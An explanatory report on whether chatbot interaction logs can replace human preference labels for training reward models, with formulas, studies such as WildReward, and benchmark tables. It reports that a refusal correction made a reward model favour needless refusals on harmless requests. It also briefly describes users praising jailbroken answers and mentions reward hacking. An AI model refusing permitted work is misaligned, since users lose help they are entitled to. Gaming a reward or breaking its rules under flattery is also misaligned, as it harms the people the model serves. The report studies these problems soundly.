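# Can passive interaction logs replace deliberate preference labels in aligning AI models?

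## Preference labels, interaction logs and reward models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. At that stage it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers then train it further to align it, or make it behave as people want. One stage of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's opinions of the model's answers. Usually someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and that judgment is called a preference label. Labels cost money and take weeks to collect. Every deployed chatbot also keeps an interaction log, a record of what users did and wrote without being asked to judge anything. For example, users copy an answer, rephrase a question, tap a heart or close the window. Developers would like to know whether these logs can replace preference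 labels.

Preference labels have a narrower role in training than they did when ChatGPT came out. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to September 2026, treats RLHF as one part of a longer training process. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now train models on the results of that check. Preference labels matter most where no such check exists, for qualities such as tone, style and level of detail that people recognise more easily than they can define.

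### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Professional labellers, organised by specialised vendors, produce most of the labels for the best-known models. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Labellers often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a choice between A and B before training. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because labellers only have to judge it better than the other one. Labels also become less useful as models change, because they work best on answers from the current family of models.

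Some preference labels come from ordinary users. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they preferred. Although these choices are made in a live product, they are preference labels because the company asked for them.

From many such choices developers build a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number: the higher the number, the better people should like the answer. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

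P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another score.

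The reward model then trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty. In the standard form the chatbot maximises

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, the developer takes answers written by the new model, divides each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The developer also sets β, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model.

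Lambert derives an exact solution to the formula. The ideal new model gives each answer its old probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.5, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7.4, and an undeserved half point multiplies them by about 2.7. Small scoring errors can therefore greatly change what the chatbot writes if they consistently favor the same kinds of answers, so it matters a lot where the scores come from.

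### What an interaction log holds

Logs consist partly of behaviour, such as copying an answer, regenerating it, editing it, or leaving. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta report on its own chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add whether the user continues the conversation and whether they return the next day. In *UXBench*, using logs from a large Chinese assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) flag an answer as skimmed when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in under 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. A 100-character answer therefore counts as skimmed if the user replies in less than 15 seconds. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) record mouse movements and, through webcams, where people look. On long answers the mouse follows the eyes fairly closely, because people have to scroll.

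None of this behaviour has a fixed meaning. Hong and colleagues point out that people share an answer because they like it or because they want to complain about it. A user who leaves may have found what they came for or given up.

The wording of the user's next message is often clearer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort the feedback in these messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says the answer was wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. The amount of feedback found depends heavily on the counting method. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The model labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues annotated 109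 conversations by hand, some of them also from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as feedback even when the user expresses no opinion.

Rephrased requests are weak evidence of what a user prefers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asks for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, gets a list, and sends the same request again with the word "Best" added. The user presumably wanted something better, but the log doesn't show what was wrong with the first list. In another example, a user who has received twenty ideas for summer-camp themes asks for twenty more, and then another twenty. The paper classes the last request as a renewed attempt at a failed one, but it could just as easily come from someone who liked the ideas.

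User reactions, the hearts and thumbs that people give unprompted, are the signals that look most like labels, but they are very rare. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. Hong and colleagues counted 65 presses of the dislike button in 40,000 sessions, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. A developer who wants a lot of data therefore has to rely on the vaguer signals.

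Much of the literature divides feedback into "explicit" and "implicit", but papers use the terms inconsistently. Han and colleagues call hearts implicit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in effect do the same in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, where they list liking with copying and sharing and reserve "explicit" for ratings and side-by-side comparisons. Hong and colleagues and Chang and colleagues call the like button explicit. Papers also disagree about verbal praise. Liu and colleagues treat "good job" as implicit feedback, while *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) treats it as explicit. For the choice between logs and labels, the useful distinction is between judgments that someone requested and all other feedback, which puts hearts with the logs.

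A reward model can learn from either preference labels or interaction logs, but the training differs somewhat. A log normally holds one answer per prompt, so it doesn't supply the pairs that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Han and colleagues instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Peng and colleagues translate follow-up messages into four levels of satisfaction and train a model to predict the level. Both are log-derived reward models, and both are trained on contrasts between answers to different questions from different people.

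### Causes, comparisons and missing feedback

A developer wants to know whether answer A or answer B would have served a user better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes reward modelling in the standard statistical language for such questions. Each case has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it, and the causal effect is the difference between them. A log contains only one of these outcomes. A preference label comes closer to capturing both because the same person reads both answers to the same prompt, but it records that person's opinion after reading them rather than what happened when someone used them.

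Ordinary logs are observational data, because nobody assigned at random which user received which answer. Han and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, which companies call an A/B test when it is done online. They assigned users at random to one of three versions of Meta's chatbot and compared how often users gave each version a heart. Because the assignment was random, a difference in hearts larger than luck would produce must come from the versions. However, the test compares whole versions, so it does not show which individual answers were better.

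Without random assignment, a third factor can influence both what people receive and how they respond, which is called confounding. Liu and colleagues found an example in their data. Some users were trying to talk a model into breaking its rules. Their prompts drew out improper answers, and they praised the model to keep it going. Improper answers and praise therefore appear together in the log because of what these particular users wanted. A reward model trained on the log could score such answers as if people in general liked them.

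Interaction logs also suffer from selection bias, because the cases with recorded feedback differ systematically from the cases without it. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, some participants said they stop giving any once the system "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Others said they abandon the task if it is not working within 15 to 20 minutes. If many users behave like this, the logs will contain plenty of complaints about moderate failures but few about the worst ones.

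Statisticians reason about such gaps using the propensity, the probability that a case receives a treatment or, for logs, that a user leaves feedback on an answer. Wang and colleagues observe that people copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed. In their model, a user copies an answer exactly when the user is both satisfied and inclined to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of users are satisfied in both settings, and that the propensity to copy is 40% for factual answers and 2% for chat. The copy rates in the log will then be 28% and 1.4%. If these rates are taken as a measure of satisfaction, the chat answers will look twenty times worse.

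Researchers in other fields have studied how much such distortions mislead in practice by using within-study comparisons, in which they estimate the same effect with and without random assignment and report the difference.

### Replacing labels for what, and judged how

Whether logs can replace labels depends on what the labels are used for. Developers use them to rank answers to one prompt, to train a model, and to decide whether to release a new version, and these uses tolerate different errors. A release decision needs only an average. Han and colleagues, for example, score candidate models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, where random mistakes about single answers largely cancel out. Those mistakes don't cancel out in a ranking of two particular answers. Training tolerates errors even less, because it pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores well, including text that raises the score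 without being any better (reward hacking). A signal might therefore be good enough for a release decision and still be dangerous to train on.

The answer also depends on how the reward models are tested. Peng and colleagues test their log-derived reward model partly on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which rest mainly on human comparisons. Logs can match labels on such a test, but the score won't reflect anything they capture that the labels missed. Labels have known faults. Labellers tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter their own beliefs, and they disagree with one another. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the five most active labellers of a large set of summaries, at least one dissented on 49% of the items. Such verdicts are usually merged, often by majority vote, so the majority's taste becomes the standard.

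AI judges, a cheaper substitute for human labellers, can also miss improvements that come from user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had a model rewrite each answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. They then looked at the cases in which only the rewrite with the complaint removed the error. The AI judge preferred that rewrite in 54.6% of these cases when a strong model did the rewriting, and in 80.9% when a weaker model did. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, but the automatic check of whether a rewrite had met the complaint agreed only weakly with human readers, so the result with planted errors deserves more weight. Studies that score user feedback with an AI judge can therefore underestimate its usefulness.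 The remaining option is to measure what users do later, ideally in a randomised experiment, though a heart or a return visit may not mean that the chatbot served them well.

There are three competing views on whether interaction logs can replace preference labels. Peng and colleagues argue that they can, because a reward model can learn from carefully filtered ordinary conversations without preference pairs. The second view is that labels are still necessary because the feedback users leave in logs is too sparse and noisy to train on alone. Liu and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view. Wang and colleagues take the third view, that raw logs are misleading but are sufficient once a statistical model has corrected for who leaves feedback and when.

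## The case for learning reward models from logs alone

Supporters of training on logs alone argue that a chatbot should satisfy its users, who have a real task and a stake in whether the answer helps, rather than hired labellers, who read somebody else's question and follow a company's guidelines. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta paper on learning from ordinary conversations, objects that existing training data reflect "the opinions and heuristics of annotators in unnatural scenarios". Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *WildFeedback* that a small group of labellers may not share the preferences of the wider public.

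Users also differ in their preferences. The Meta researchers had a language model summarise the past conversations of 5,000 WildChat users. According to these summaries, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. Neither one set of guidelines nor one reward model trained on everyone's logs can suit both groups, so the researchers give their model a summary of each user's tastes.

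Guidelines do make labels more accurate. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same labellers work in three ways and trained a reward model on each set of labels. When the labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol, which included search engines and AI tools for checking facts and code. A user who believes a false answer won't complain about it, so some errors that these labellers would catch won't show up in a log.

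The second argument is cost, since a developer who already has the conversations pays to process them but not to have them labelled. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 different models, and found feedback in 77 of them. They then used an open language model to search the whole collection, and it returned 173,859 pieces of feedback. The search made many errors. In the conversations they had read themselves, the model found 58 of the 101 cases of feedback and flagged another 76 passages that they had not counted as feedback.

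Logs also stay current because they contain answers from whatever model the company is running, while preference labels become outdated as models change. The public studies hardly test this advantage. For example, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained much newer models on WildChat conversations with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

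### How WildReward turns replies into scores

The most direct evidence for this view comes from WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat without any preference pairs. They kept the English and Chinese conversations and removed those that needed images, web searches or outside documents. For each remaining answer, a language model called gpt-oss-120b read the user's next message and assigned one of five grades:

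- explicit rejection ("This is wrong")
- correction of an error ("You forgot to mention the limitations")
- neutral or unclear ("Okay, next question")
- positive engagement ("Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?")
- explicit satisfaction ("Thanks, this solves it")

Clear feedback was scarce, and most of the 10,000 follow-up messages in a trial sample were neutral. The researchers inspected 200 of these messages themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The other 14% were related follow-up questions, which might imply some unstated approval.

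Peng and colleagues tried to recover these hidden positives by assuming that a user who praised one answer had probably also liked the neighbouring answers on the same topic. They therefore relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and the two had a similarity score above 0.6. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked the assumption on only 20 cases, of which 18 supported it.

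Next, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find cases where users had marked the chatbot down for rightly refusing a dangerous request, and corrected about 572 such labels. They discarded the messages that were still neutral. This left 186,000 examples, graded from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction.

Discarding the neutral messages means ignoring users who don't express an opinion. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026), an industrial study of the same kind of signal, also leaves out conversations without a readable reaction, and warns that some of those users may have been dissatisfied. Even when users do reply, their messages can be hard to interpret. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) compared users' messages with the same users' reports of dissatisfaction. Their measure averages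 the share of flagged messages that came from dissatisfied users. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and their best models scored at most about 33%. A pipeline that uses only messages will therefore miss or misjudge a lot of dissatisfaction.

The training method, ordinal regression, turns each grade y into three yes-or-no questions: is it above 1, above 2, above 3? The reward model gives a probability P(y > k) for each question, and training minimises

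L = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) · ln P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · ln(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

Here 1(y > k) equals 1 if the true grade is above k and 0 if it isn't. The score of an answer is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

which is the grade that the model expects on average. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is then 2.6. If the true grade was 3, the correct replies are yes, yes and no, and the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72. If the true grade was 1, all three should have been no, and the loss is about 3.32. The loss uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal, although the final score does treat them as equal.

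Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, WildReward's score is on a fixed scale from 1 to 4, so a developer could in principle use it to compare answers to different questions or to block every answer below some threshold. On 948 held-out WildChat examples, WildReward was better than several label-trained models at separating answers users had liked from those they had disliked. This test favours WildReward, because the test labels came from much the same pipeline as its training data. Two of the researchers also reviewed the test examples and removed complaints they thought reflected personal preference rather than a poor answer, which is odd for an approach that is supposed to defer to users.

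### Scores beside label-trained models

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight older reward models, typically trained on large sets of preference pairs. The table shows two of the eight, along with two newer models from Liu, Zeng and colleagues. Peng and colleagues cite the newer work but leave its models out of their comparison. The figures are comparable because older models that appear in both papers have the same scores in each. Each number is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher, and guessing would give 50%.

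| Reward model | Trained on | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | PPE Human | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | logs | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | preference pairs | 90.2 | 62.8 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | preference pairs | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference pairs | 93.7 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | preference pairs | 96.4 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

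RM-Bench Hard tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer when the wrong one has a more attractive style. WildReward beat all eight older models on it, including two with 70 billion parameters. One of the eight scored 42.1, which is worse than guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does well because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

Results from the newer models cast doubt on this explanation. WildReward-8B and one of the Skywork models share a base model, Qwen3-8B, and score almost the same on RM-Bench Hard. At the 4B size, WildReward is slightly ahead, by 68.6 to 67.9. Much of WildReward's lead over the older models therefore probably comes from a better base model. On the other three benchmarks in the table, the Skywork model with the same base scores seven to eight points higher than WildReward.

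Its lower score on RewardBench matters less than it seems. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements above a score of about 80 on that benchmark often don't carry over to other tests. The gap on PPE Human, which records people's choices between two answers, is harder to dismiss.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to logs, since the Skywork models learned from 26 million pairs, about 140 times as many examples as WildReward had. Language models, rather than people, labelled or filtered most of those pairs, guided by a smaller set that people had checked. Human checking still seems to have been important. In an early round of the project, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The size of the dataset also explains only part of the result, because training on about 290,000 of the selected pairs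 was enough to beat the best older open model.

WildReward also worked as a training signal. Peng and colleagues had the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight answers to each prompt and used WildReward to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the chatbot directly on these pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When they picked the pairs with ArmoRM, an older reward model trained on labels, the average reached 60.4. The largest gains came on two benchmarks scored by an AI judge. When they instead prepared all the pairs in advance from the original chatbot's answers, the average reached only 58.6.

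Experiments that vary the number of users best support the argument about representativeness. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced the more accurate reward model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports the same pattern when comparing 1,268 users with 10. However, more users also bring a wider range of questions, and neither experiment separates this effect from that of more varied opinions.

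### When users mark down the right answer

The 572 corrected refusals make up about 0.3% of WildReward's training data. Peng and colleagues retrained the 4B model without the correction and tested it on dangerous requests, where the reward model should score a refusal above a compliant answer. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, so the model now scored the compliant answer higher in most cases. Users who ask for something dangerous rarely thank the chatbot for refusing, so the model may have learned about such refusals mostly from these few hundred complaints.

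The correction made the model much better at recognising when to refuse, but the model also favoured refusals more often when there was no reason for them. On harmless requests, where a helpful answer should beat a refusal, it was right 97.0% of the time without the correction and 72.0% with it.

This is a serious problem for the claim that users are the people to satisfy. gpt-oss-120b decided which refusals were right by following a prompt that listed illegal acts, violence, self-harm, sexual content, personal information and hate speech. Somebody had to choose that list, much as a company chooses the guidelines for its labellers. Shi and colleagues made a similar choice when they told their models that every preferred answer "should be safe", whatever the user had wanted. So developers who train on logs still overrule users on some subjects, and they have to know which ones. Peng and colleagues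 noticed the problem with refusals while reading a sample of messages, and benchmarks for refusals already existed. A similar error in an area that nobody tests could easily go unnoticed.

### Learning from users or from a language model

Logs don't come with grades, so in most of these studies a language model supplies them. If the model only translates the user's words into a grade, the feedback is still the user's. The WildReward prompt first instructs gpt-oss-120b to judge satisfaction from the user's latest message alone. But if that message is unclear, the prompt lets the model grade the answer itself, as positive if it is "objectively high-quality" or as rejected if it is poor. A grade assigned this way comes from the model's assessment of the answer rather than from the user's feedback.

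Peng and colleagues don't report how many grades arose this way, but their figures suggest there could be many. In the trial sample, whose prompt had no such rule, about one in 18 non-neutral messages was positive. In the full data, the share was about one in four, even before hidden positives were recovered. Other differences between the two prompts may account for some of the increase.

High benchmark scores don't show how much users contributed, because a language model can score fairly well without any user reactions. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) scored answers that no real user had reacted to. They wrote a fixed list of positive and negative replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "You didn't adhere to my instructions," and measured the probability a language model assigned to each reply after a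 given answer. An answer's score was the average log-probability of the positive replies minus that of the negative ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time across eight benchmarks. Two reward models trained on preference data scored 65.5% and 66.0%, although the best such model reached 76.3%.

Repeating the training without the users' feedback shows how much that feedback contributes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7B model on answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the untrained model in 78% of comparisons. When they trained on randomly chosen chats instead, the figure was 75%. With two other automatic judges, the gaps between the two trained models were four and six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on chat answers of any kind, which is unsurprising for a model that had not yet learned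 to chat.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* includes a similar control. In the main experiment, a model rewrote its answer after reading the user's complaint, and training taught it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the control, the model wrote a new answer without seeing the complaint or its first attempt. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the original ChatGPT answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the control 46.3% and the model trained with complaints 52.0%, so about 70% of the gain required no user feedback. Users' messages helped more with personal taste. When both models also received a summary of the user's past preferences, the one trained with complaints matched the user's taste better than ChatGPT in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 54.6% for the control.

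Even the remaining gain depended partly on labels. The Meta researchers used reward models to filter out low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored below the original. This filtering raised the gain from training on complaints from 2.5 to 23.4 points on their own test and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. They scored the rewrites with Athene-RM-8B, which Peng and colleagues list among the conventional models trained on preference pairs. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the log with answers from Llama, so the users had been complaining about different text.

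In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 found the messages in which users expressed dissatisfaction, summarised what each user wanted and wrote a better answer to match. The dataset has 20,281 examples. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the part with GPT-4's answers and compared it with a Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Their model won 45.5% of the comparisons and lost 38.8%, though Qwen 2 did a little better on one benchmark after training on UltraFeedback. These results suggest that GPT-4 produces slightly better training data when it starts from real complaints. They don't show how logs compare with human labels, because GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback.

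Developers can avoid this dependence on a labelling model by training on hearts, as Han and colleagues did, but hearts are very rare. Kleine Buening and colleagues found another way, which needs neither a labelling model nor a reward model. They show the chatbot the user's next message and check how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer:

A = ln [ P(token | conversation and user's next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

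In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the chatbot adds an unwanted explanation. The user objects. With the objection in its context, the chatbot assigns a lower probability to the extra words. If the probability of one word drops from 0.6 to 0.15, to use invented numbers, then A, the natural log of 0.15/0.6, is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in future.

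Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations and four small models. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on the same test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard technical prompts. The other two models changed little. Since no second model graded the messages or wrote better answers, these results are better evidence than WildReward's that users' replies can improve a chatbot. But the chatbot still has to interpret each reply itself, and Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results with the same kind of log.

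## The case for keeping deliberate preference labels

A preference label is the result of a small experiment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The chatbot could reply with a brief yes. It could also warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys, and add that a pharmacist can check. A labeller reads both answers and picks the more careful one. Because the question and the reader are the same for both answers, and the developer can shuffle their order, only chance or a difference between the answers can explain the choice.

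Different answers in a log go to different people. Suppose 100 nurses and 100 patients ask a chatbot this question. The chatbot uses earlier conversations to identify the nurses, and it gives the careful answer to 80 of them but only 20 of the patients. Nurses thank it less often than patients do, but both groups thank it more often for the careful answer.

| Users who said thank you | Careful answer | Brief answer |
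|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Patients | 7 of 20 (35%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 19 of 100 (19%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The brief answer earns more thanks overall because most of the people who received it were patients, who say thank you more readily. A reward model trained on this log would score the brief answer higher, although both groups responded better to the careful one. If each person had compared the two answers, this difference between the groups wouldn't have mattered. Advertising researchers have far larger logs and have still concluded that they need experiments.

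A labeller also gives a verdict on every pair. In the example, 155 of the 200 users said nothing, and their silence could mean anything. Automatic searches also miss much of the feedback users do leave. When Liu, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

Finally, the developer can choose which cases to label. People with only one kidney may rarely ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, but a developer can write a hundred such questions and pay doctors to compare the answers. With a log, the developer has to wait for users to ask them. WildReward depended on a few hundred corrected examples to handle dangerous requests.

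### What users' complaints added in training

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of users' complaints can improve a model. They drew 20,000 conversations for each training set from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, wrote new answers under three conditions. In the first, it answered randomly chosen messages. In the second, it answered messages whose original answers had drawn complaints. In the third, it answered messages of the second kind but was also shown the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they also trained both with KTO, a method that simply encourages answers that users praised and discourages answers they complained about.

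GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has real requests about five times as long, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
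| Praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints led to models that scored higher on MT-Bench but lower on WildBench, where Mistral lost almost 20 points. With LMSYS data, the WildBench losses were smaller, about 4 and 7.5 points, but only Vicuna gained on MT-Bench.

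Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The ibuprofen question shows how this could happen. A user might complain, "You should have told me about lisinopril, that's what I take." A rewrite that discusses lisinopril suits this user but is an odd answer to a question that never mentioned the drug. Such complaints seem common. In their study of AI judges, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, and it classed only 48% as useful for everyone who asks the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

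Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that results like those of Liu, Zhang and Choi arise because AI judges overlook fixes to the problem a user raised and reward better style instead. In their own test on real conversations, a strong model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when shown the user's complaint and 70% without it. A weaker model did so in 53% and 26%. Such scoring may explain part of the loss on WildBench, but Liu, Zhang and Choi also compared the rewrites directly, using a reward model that could see the complaint. The rewrite based on the complaint scored higher in only 48% of cases for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. Neither study trained a model on human preference labels, so the results show that complaints are hard to use, but not that labels would have worked better.

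### Why the source of the question matters

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out what a reward model needs from its data. They treat a prompt with its two answers as the treatment and the labeller's choice as the outcome. The reward model has to predict what people would choose for prompts and answers that nobody has labelled. Three assumptions would justify reading such predictions directly from the data:

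- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one this person would make for this prompt and these answers.
- Unconfoundedness: no hidden trait of the labellers affects both the texts they see and the answers they prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for text because almost every long answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two weaker assumptions. A limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, must account for people's preferences, and every combination of these features must be possible in the data. If long answers are always the accurate ones, researchers cannot tell which of the two qualities people value, however much data they collect.

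Even preference labels can be confounded. In one example, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. If the same people write the prompts and choose between the answers, the reward model may learn that everyone likes jargon. Each comparison holds the person fixed, but the model learns from many comparisons made by different people. The same problem can arise when ChatGPT users choose between two answers to their own questions, and it is worse for logs, which don't even contain a comparison. A developer can avoid it by assigning prompts to labellers at random.

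To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. Its labellers judged answers to ordinary requests on helpfulness and answers to provocative requests on harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the opposite combinations. They built training sets of 30,000 examples, varying the share in which the labeller's aim matched the type of request from half to all, and gave the reward model the labeller's aim as an input.

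When half the training cases matched, the basic reward model predicted 60.9% of choices correctly on new matching cases and 60.0% on mismatched ones. When all of them matched, its accuracy was 64.1% on matching cases and 54.9% on mismatched ones, not far above guessing. A more elaborate model, designed to ignore the type of request, raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 55.9% to 58.9% when 90% of the training cases matched. When all of them matched, its accuracy on mismatched cases was only 53.5%, so the design couldn't make up for comparisons missing from the data. Real logs would be harder still to learn from, because they don't record what each user was trying to achieve.

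A second experiment suggests that developers might not notice such a failure. The researchers varied how strongly truthfulness and following instructions were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full source dataset is 0.63.

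Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers should intervene instead of collecting whatever preferences come in. They recommend comparing answers that differ in a single feature, choosing pairs about which the reward model is unsure, and asking people for their reasons. For the ibuprofen question, a developer could write a careful answer as short as the brief one so that length can't explain the choice, but developers can't control answers this way in an ordinary log.

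### When behaviour and judgment part ways

Even a perfect estimate of what makes people stay or come back might not reveal what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

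They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model takes the reflective side's view as what the user really wants. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side still carries on to the next item with probability p. The reflective side enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user then wastes time on another p/(1 − p). If the user visits at all, the averages are

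items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative net value stays away. The table shows what happens if v is 1.6 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

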